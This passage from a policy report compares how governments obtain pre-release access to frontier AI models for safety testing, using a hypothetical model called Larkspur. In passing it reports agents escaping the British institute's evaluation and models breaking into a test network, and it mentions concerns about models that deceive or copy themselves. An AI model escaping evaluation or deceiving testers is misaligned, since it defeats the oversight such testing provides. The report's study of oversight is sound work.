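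On November 18, an expert panel convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended that the state license auditors, revoke the licenses of those that lose their independence, and consider assigning auditors to companies. The state would also set the baseline standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Larkspur's maker could then no longer replace an evaluator that had criticized it. Nuclear regulation suggests a further safeguard. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants but has long limited how many years each can stay at one site, so that they don't grow too close to the operator.

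Letting the state assign auditors would bring back a milder form of political favoritism, because a governor could send a hostile auditor to a company that had opposed him. Drawing auditors at random from the licensed list would mostly prevent that, if enough of them had the skill to examine a frontier model.

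## Which governments get access first, and which require it by law?

A government can get early access to a frontier model because the developer agrees or because the law requires it. Britain relies on voluntary agreements and has probably tested more unreleased American models than any other foreign government. The European Union and China rely on law, but the EU's strongest powers begin only when a model goes on sale, and Chinese officials mostly test for forbidden content rather than dangerous abilities.

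### Britain's access by agreement

After the Bletchley summit of November 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, presented testing before release as something the leading developers had accepted. But in April 2024, Politico reported that most of them had still not let the UK AI Safety Institute test a model before its release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but hard to carry out. About two months later, Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before release.

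The British government then signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July. Both also cover the use of AI in public services. The AI Security Institute has since announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. Its testers also gained deeper access. By September 2025, developers had given the institute what Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, describes as "deep system access". For tests published in December 2026, the institute had two OpenAI models with their safeguards disabled, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

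The institute still has no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). Parliament also can't easily find out which models the institute receives. In January 2026, Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, declined to tell Parliament whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access as Google had for Gemini 3, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Five months later, while Fable 5 was switched off, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had received both Mythos and Fable before release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Ministers can evidently disclose access when they want to, so their silence about other models isn't evidence either way.

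Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto, but it has not passed any. In October 2026, Narayan said only that the government would "legislate wherever necessary" (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). Breese reports that ministers were struggling to agree how far the rules should go (*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026). The bill that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to pass on November 30 sets cybersecurity duties for hospitals, energy companies and data centers (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). It protects organizations that a model like Larkspur could be used to attack, but it doesn't require anyone to give the government access to Larkspur.

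Some members of Parliament doubt that voluntary testing covers enough. In a May 2026 debate, Anneliese Dodds, a Labour member, complained that the institute's pre-release work had not stopped xAI's Grok from producing more than three million sexualized images, according to Westminster Brief. Answering an earlier question, the minister had said that British rules apply mainly where people use an AI system. That approach makes some sense, because it doesn't take a month of secret testing to discover that an image generator will produce sexualized images of people, and a regulator that could fine the company would be more useful.

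### The American request of September 2026

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a set of American organizations. It was the first Anthropic model that the British institute did not get to evaluate before release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organization outside the United States had the model.

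On September 24, Politico reported a likely explanation. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American agencies had tested them. A senior official said the White House wanted to secure American systems first. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

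That claim is hard to reconcile with the record, because the British tested Mythos, Fable 5 and Astra before their releases. The claim could still be true if American testers went first each time and left the British enough time before the launch. In that case, the request would have formalized an existing order of priority. But no foreign testers received Mythos 5.1 before its launch, which suggests a change in practice.

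Neither company publicly objected. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and a British official confirmed the request, according to *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, Business Standard's version of the Bloomberg story. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, but it had written in its launch post for Mythos 5.1 that it was coordinating with the US government to bring in domestic and international partners as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of Politico's report. The companies had to disappoint either the British testers or the White House, which had recently forced one of them to switch off a product.

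The administration reversed the request within weeks. The Telegraph first reported the reversal on October 11, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), and Narayan confirmed it the next day. He credited a summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. For Anthropic's models, it lasted at least 40 days, counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1.

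The institute did get at least one more model early. OpenAI said in December that British testers had worked on a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, according to TRT Haber's Turkish report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. But the terms of the reversal are not public. American agencies may still get access first, and Conner noted in October that outsiders don't know whether the unpublished American framework restricts sharing with foreign governments. Asked whether the deal would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

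If the Americans go first, the time left for the British depends on the length of the partner stage. On Larkspur's timetable, American testers have the model from May 10 to June 9, 2027. British testers who start on June 9 and take 20 business days finish on July 7, a week before the public release. If the company cuts the partner stage to two weeks, the British get half the time they need. If the company releases the model publicly on June 9, the British get it on the same day as everyone else, and the company has still complied with the American request.

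### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold or will meet it, which can be before training ends.

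Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. The office can evaluate a model if the developer's documents aren't enough to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including access to the source code, and it can appoint outside experts to run the tests. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which no British or American testing body can do.

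These powers don't clearly apply to a model before its release. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Commission still expects developers to assess systemic risks from the start of training, so Larkspur's maker would have to do that in February. But the AI Office would not have a firm right to demand access to the model until July 14, when customers in Europe get it.

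Most of what European officials learn earlier comes through the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which developers can follow to show they meet the Act's requirements. Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the code's safety chapter writes a report on the model's risks, its test results and why it considers the risks acceptable. It must send the AI Office this report by the release date, or up to 15 business days later if it sends a shorter version by the release date. Officials might read the full report on Larkspur on August 4, three weeks after the public got the model. Signatories must also report serious incidents, within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure and within five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

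A developer can also avoid European regulators' powers by keeping a model out of Europe. Mythos 5.1 went only to American organizations, so it was presumably not on the European market. Anthropic had earlier shared the first Mythos with the British institute, even though the institute had no power to demand it. Anthropic did not share that model with the AI Office.

### China

China comes closest to requiring official approval before launch. Under rules in force since August 15, 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion must first complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The rules don't cover models that a company develops or uses internally without offering them to the public in mainland China. A Chinese model like Larkspur could therefore write code for its developer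 for months before the filing requirement applied.

The company does much of the testing itself, following a national standard that took effect in November 2025 and largely repeats technical requirements from 2024. The requirements list 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and infringement of personal rights. The company compiles at least 2,000 test questions. People then check the answers to at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it shouldn't answer, such as politically forbidden ones. It may refuse no more than 5% of a set of acceptable questions, including some on Chinese politics and history, so a company can't pass by blocking every mention of politics.

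Officials also run their own tests. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that local branches of the regulator were testing models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba with batches of questions, many of them about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping, and reviewing training data and safety procedures. The regulator publishes a list of approved services, but not their scores.

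A Chinese-style content review examines only the public version of a model. Larkspur's public version helped break into 2 programs and the version without refusals helped break into 31, so the review would at best reflect only the first result. A model that knew how to make a nerve agent but reliably refused to explain it would pass, whereas British testers would want a version that answered. The 2024 requirements urged companies to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological and chemical weapons, but set no test for any of these.

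### What American states can see

Three American states have laws that give officials information about frontier models. California's took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires a large developer to publish its safety framework and, when it releases a new frontier model, a report summarizing its risk assessments. The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

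One Californian requirement applies before release. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. If Larkspur's engineers began using the model on April 12 and the next summary were due at the end of June, the state would learn of that use two weeks before the public release. The summary would be the company's own account, and journalists couldn't request it because the state's public-records law doesn't cover it.

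New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires published safety plans and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents to the state. Illinois has gone further on outside audits, which could show officials whether a company follows its own plan. None of the three gives state staff access to the model for testing.

### The systems compared

| System | Timing | Depth | Legal force | Who sees the results |
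|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Up to 30 days before trusted partners, for covered models | The model, often with reduced safeguards | Voluntary, but officials have used export law against one developer | Officials and, at their discretion, the developer; little published since June 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Before and after release, if the developer agrees | The model, in some tests with safeguards disabled | Voluntary | The developer and the government; the public when the institute publishes |
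| European Union | Notification during training; a risk report around release; the model itself from release | Documents first, then the model and source code on demand | Binding, with fines of up to 3% of turnover | The Commission; the public may see summaries |
| China | Before a public launch | Answers from the public version, training data and safety procedures | Binding | The internet regulator; the public sees only which services passed |
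| California | Regular summaries during internal use; a public report at release | The company's documents | Binding, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | The public sees the release report; the state sees the rest |
| New York | From January 2027, plans and incident reports | The company's documents | Binding, with fines | The public sees the plans; the state sees incident reports |

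Among Western governments, those with the deepest access have the weakest legal claim to it. This is partly because developers are more willing to share a model without safeguards with testers who can't fine them for what they find. Most frontier developers are also American, so the US government can influence them without a statute.

### What allies lose when one state goes first

In the December 2026 tests, OpenAI's two newest models broke into a simulated company network that the institute had built to be hard to attack and had expected to use for much longer. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error made the attack easier than intended, so the result doesn't prove that well-defended companies are exposed. But it led the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity authority, to tell organizations to revisit their risk assessments. If only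 American agencies had tested the models, British officials would have depended on them for the warning, and the American testing center had largely stopped publishing by then.

An ally can fall a few weeks or several months behind, depending on how the developer releases the model. If the model goes on sale worldwide, foreign testers can buy access that day, although they get the filtered version. If the developer restricts it to American customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, foreign testers may have to wait until an open-weight model catches up. The AI Security Institute estimates that leading open models perform about as well at hacking as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. A government could study those open models to prepare for attacks, but criminals could download them on the same day.

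The United States has a serious reason for going first, because each additional tester could leak the model or misuse it by accident. Agents had escaped from the British institute's evaluation two months earlier. Securing American systems first also helps allies to some extent, because a company that fixes a flaw in a web browser usually sends the update to users everywhere. But it doesn't help with flaws in a control system that only British water companies use, or in a network that one hospital has set up badly. American testers are unlikely to look for those flaws, and British officials can't look for them without the model.

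Allies can also lose influence, because a developer that has already changed a model to satisfy American testers has little time to do the same for British ones. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that decisions about who may use these models are moving out of open politics and into national-security channels. The September request fits that description, since Britain's Parliament had no vote on it and the public learned of it from unnamed sources.

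British writers have proposed several responses. UK Sovereign AI's *24 months* compares access to advanced AI with access to energy or ammunition and argues for companies that answer to Britain, though that would take years. A University of Surrey press release about a paper on the June export controls recommends listing the loss of frontier AI on national risk registers and negotiating access guarantees between governments rather than relying on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee would have protected Britain in September only if the White House had felt bound by it, but breaking a signed promise to an ally would at least do more diplomatic damage than phoning two companies.

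### The case for testing together

The governments that would benefit from shared testing already have an organization for it. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. It was renamed in December 2025 as a network for AI measurement, evaluation and science, with Britain as coordinator. Its first joint exercise tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Because anyone could download that model's weights, the members could compare methods without asking a developer or the White House for access, but they learned nothing about an unreleased model.

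Institutes could divide the work of testing unreleased models, with one testing hacking, another testing biology, and a third checking whether the safeguards hold in Japanese or Swahili. They could also catch one another's mistakes. If two institutes each have a 60% chance of finding a particular weakness, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is 84% (1 − 0.4²). In practice the gain would be smaller because, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several institutes already run their tests on Inspect, the British institute's free software, and a bug in it could distort all their results.

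Support for international cooperation in testing new models grew in late 2026. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called for more of it, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* (2026). Burnham offered the British institute's expertise to other countries and wants the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" that would let independent experts check how developers manage risks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. They advise it to rely less on early access and develop other work, such as setting standards for British companies that test AI.

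The network can share its methods freely, but developers own the models, and the September request showed that the White House can influence who gets access to them. American officials might accept an agreement that gave their agencies a head start of a fixed number of days, kept the model on the developer's servers, and let the other institutes all test it there at the same time. For Larkspur, a ten-day head start would have American testers begin on May 10 and British and Japanese testers on May 20, eight weeks before the release.
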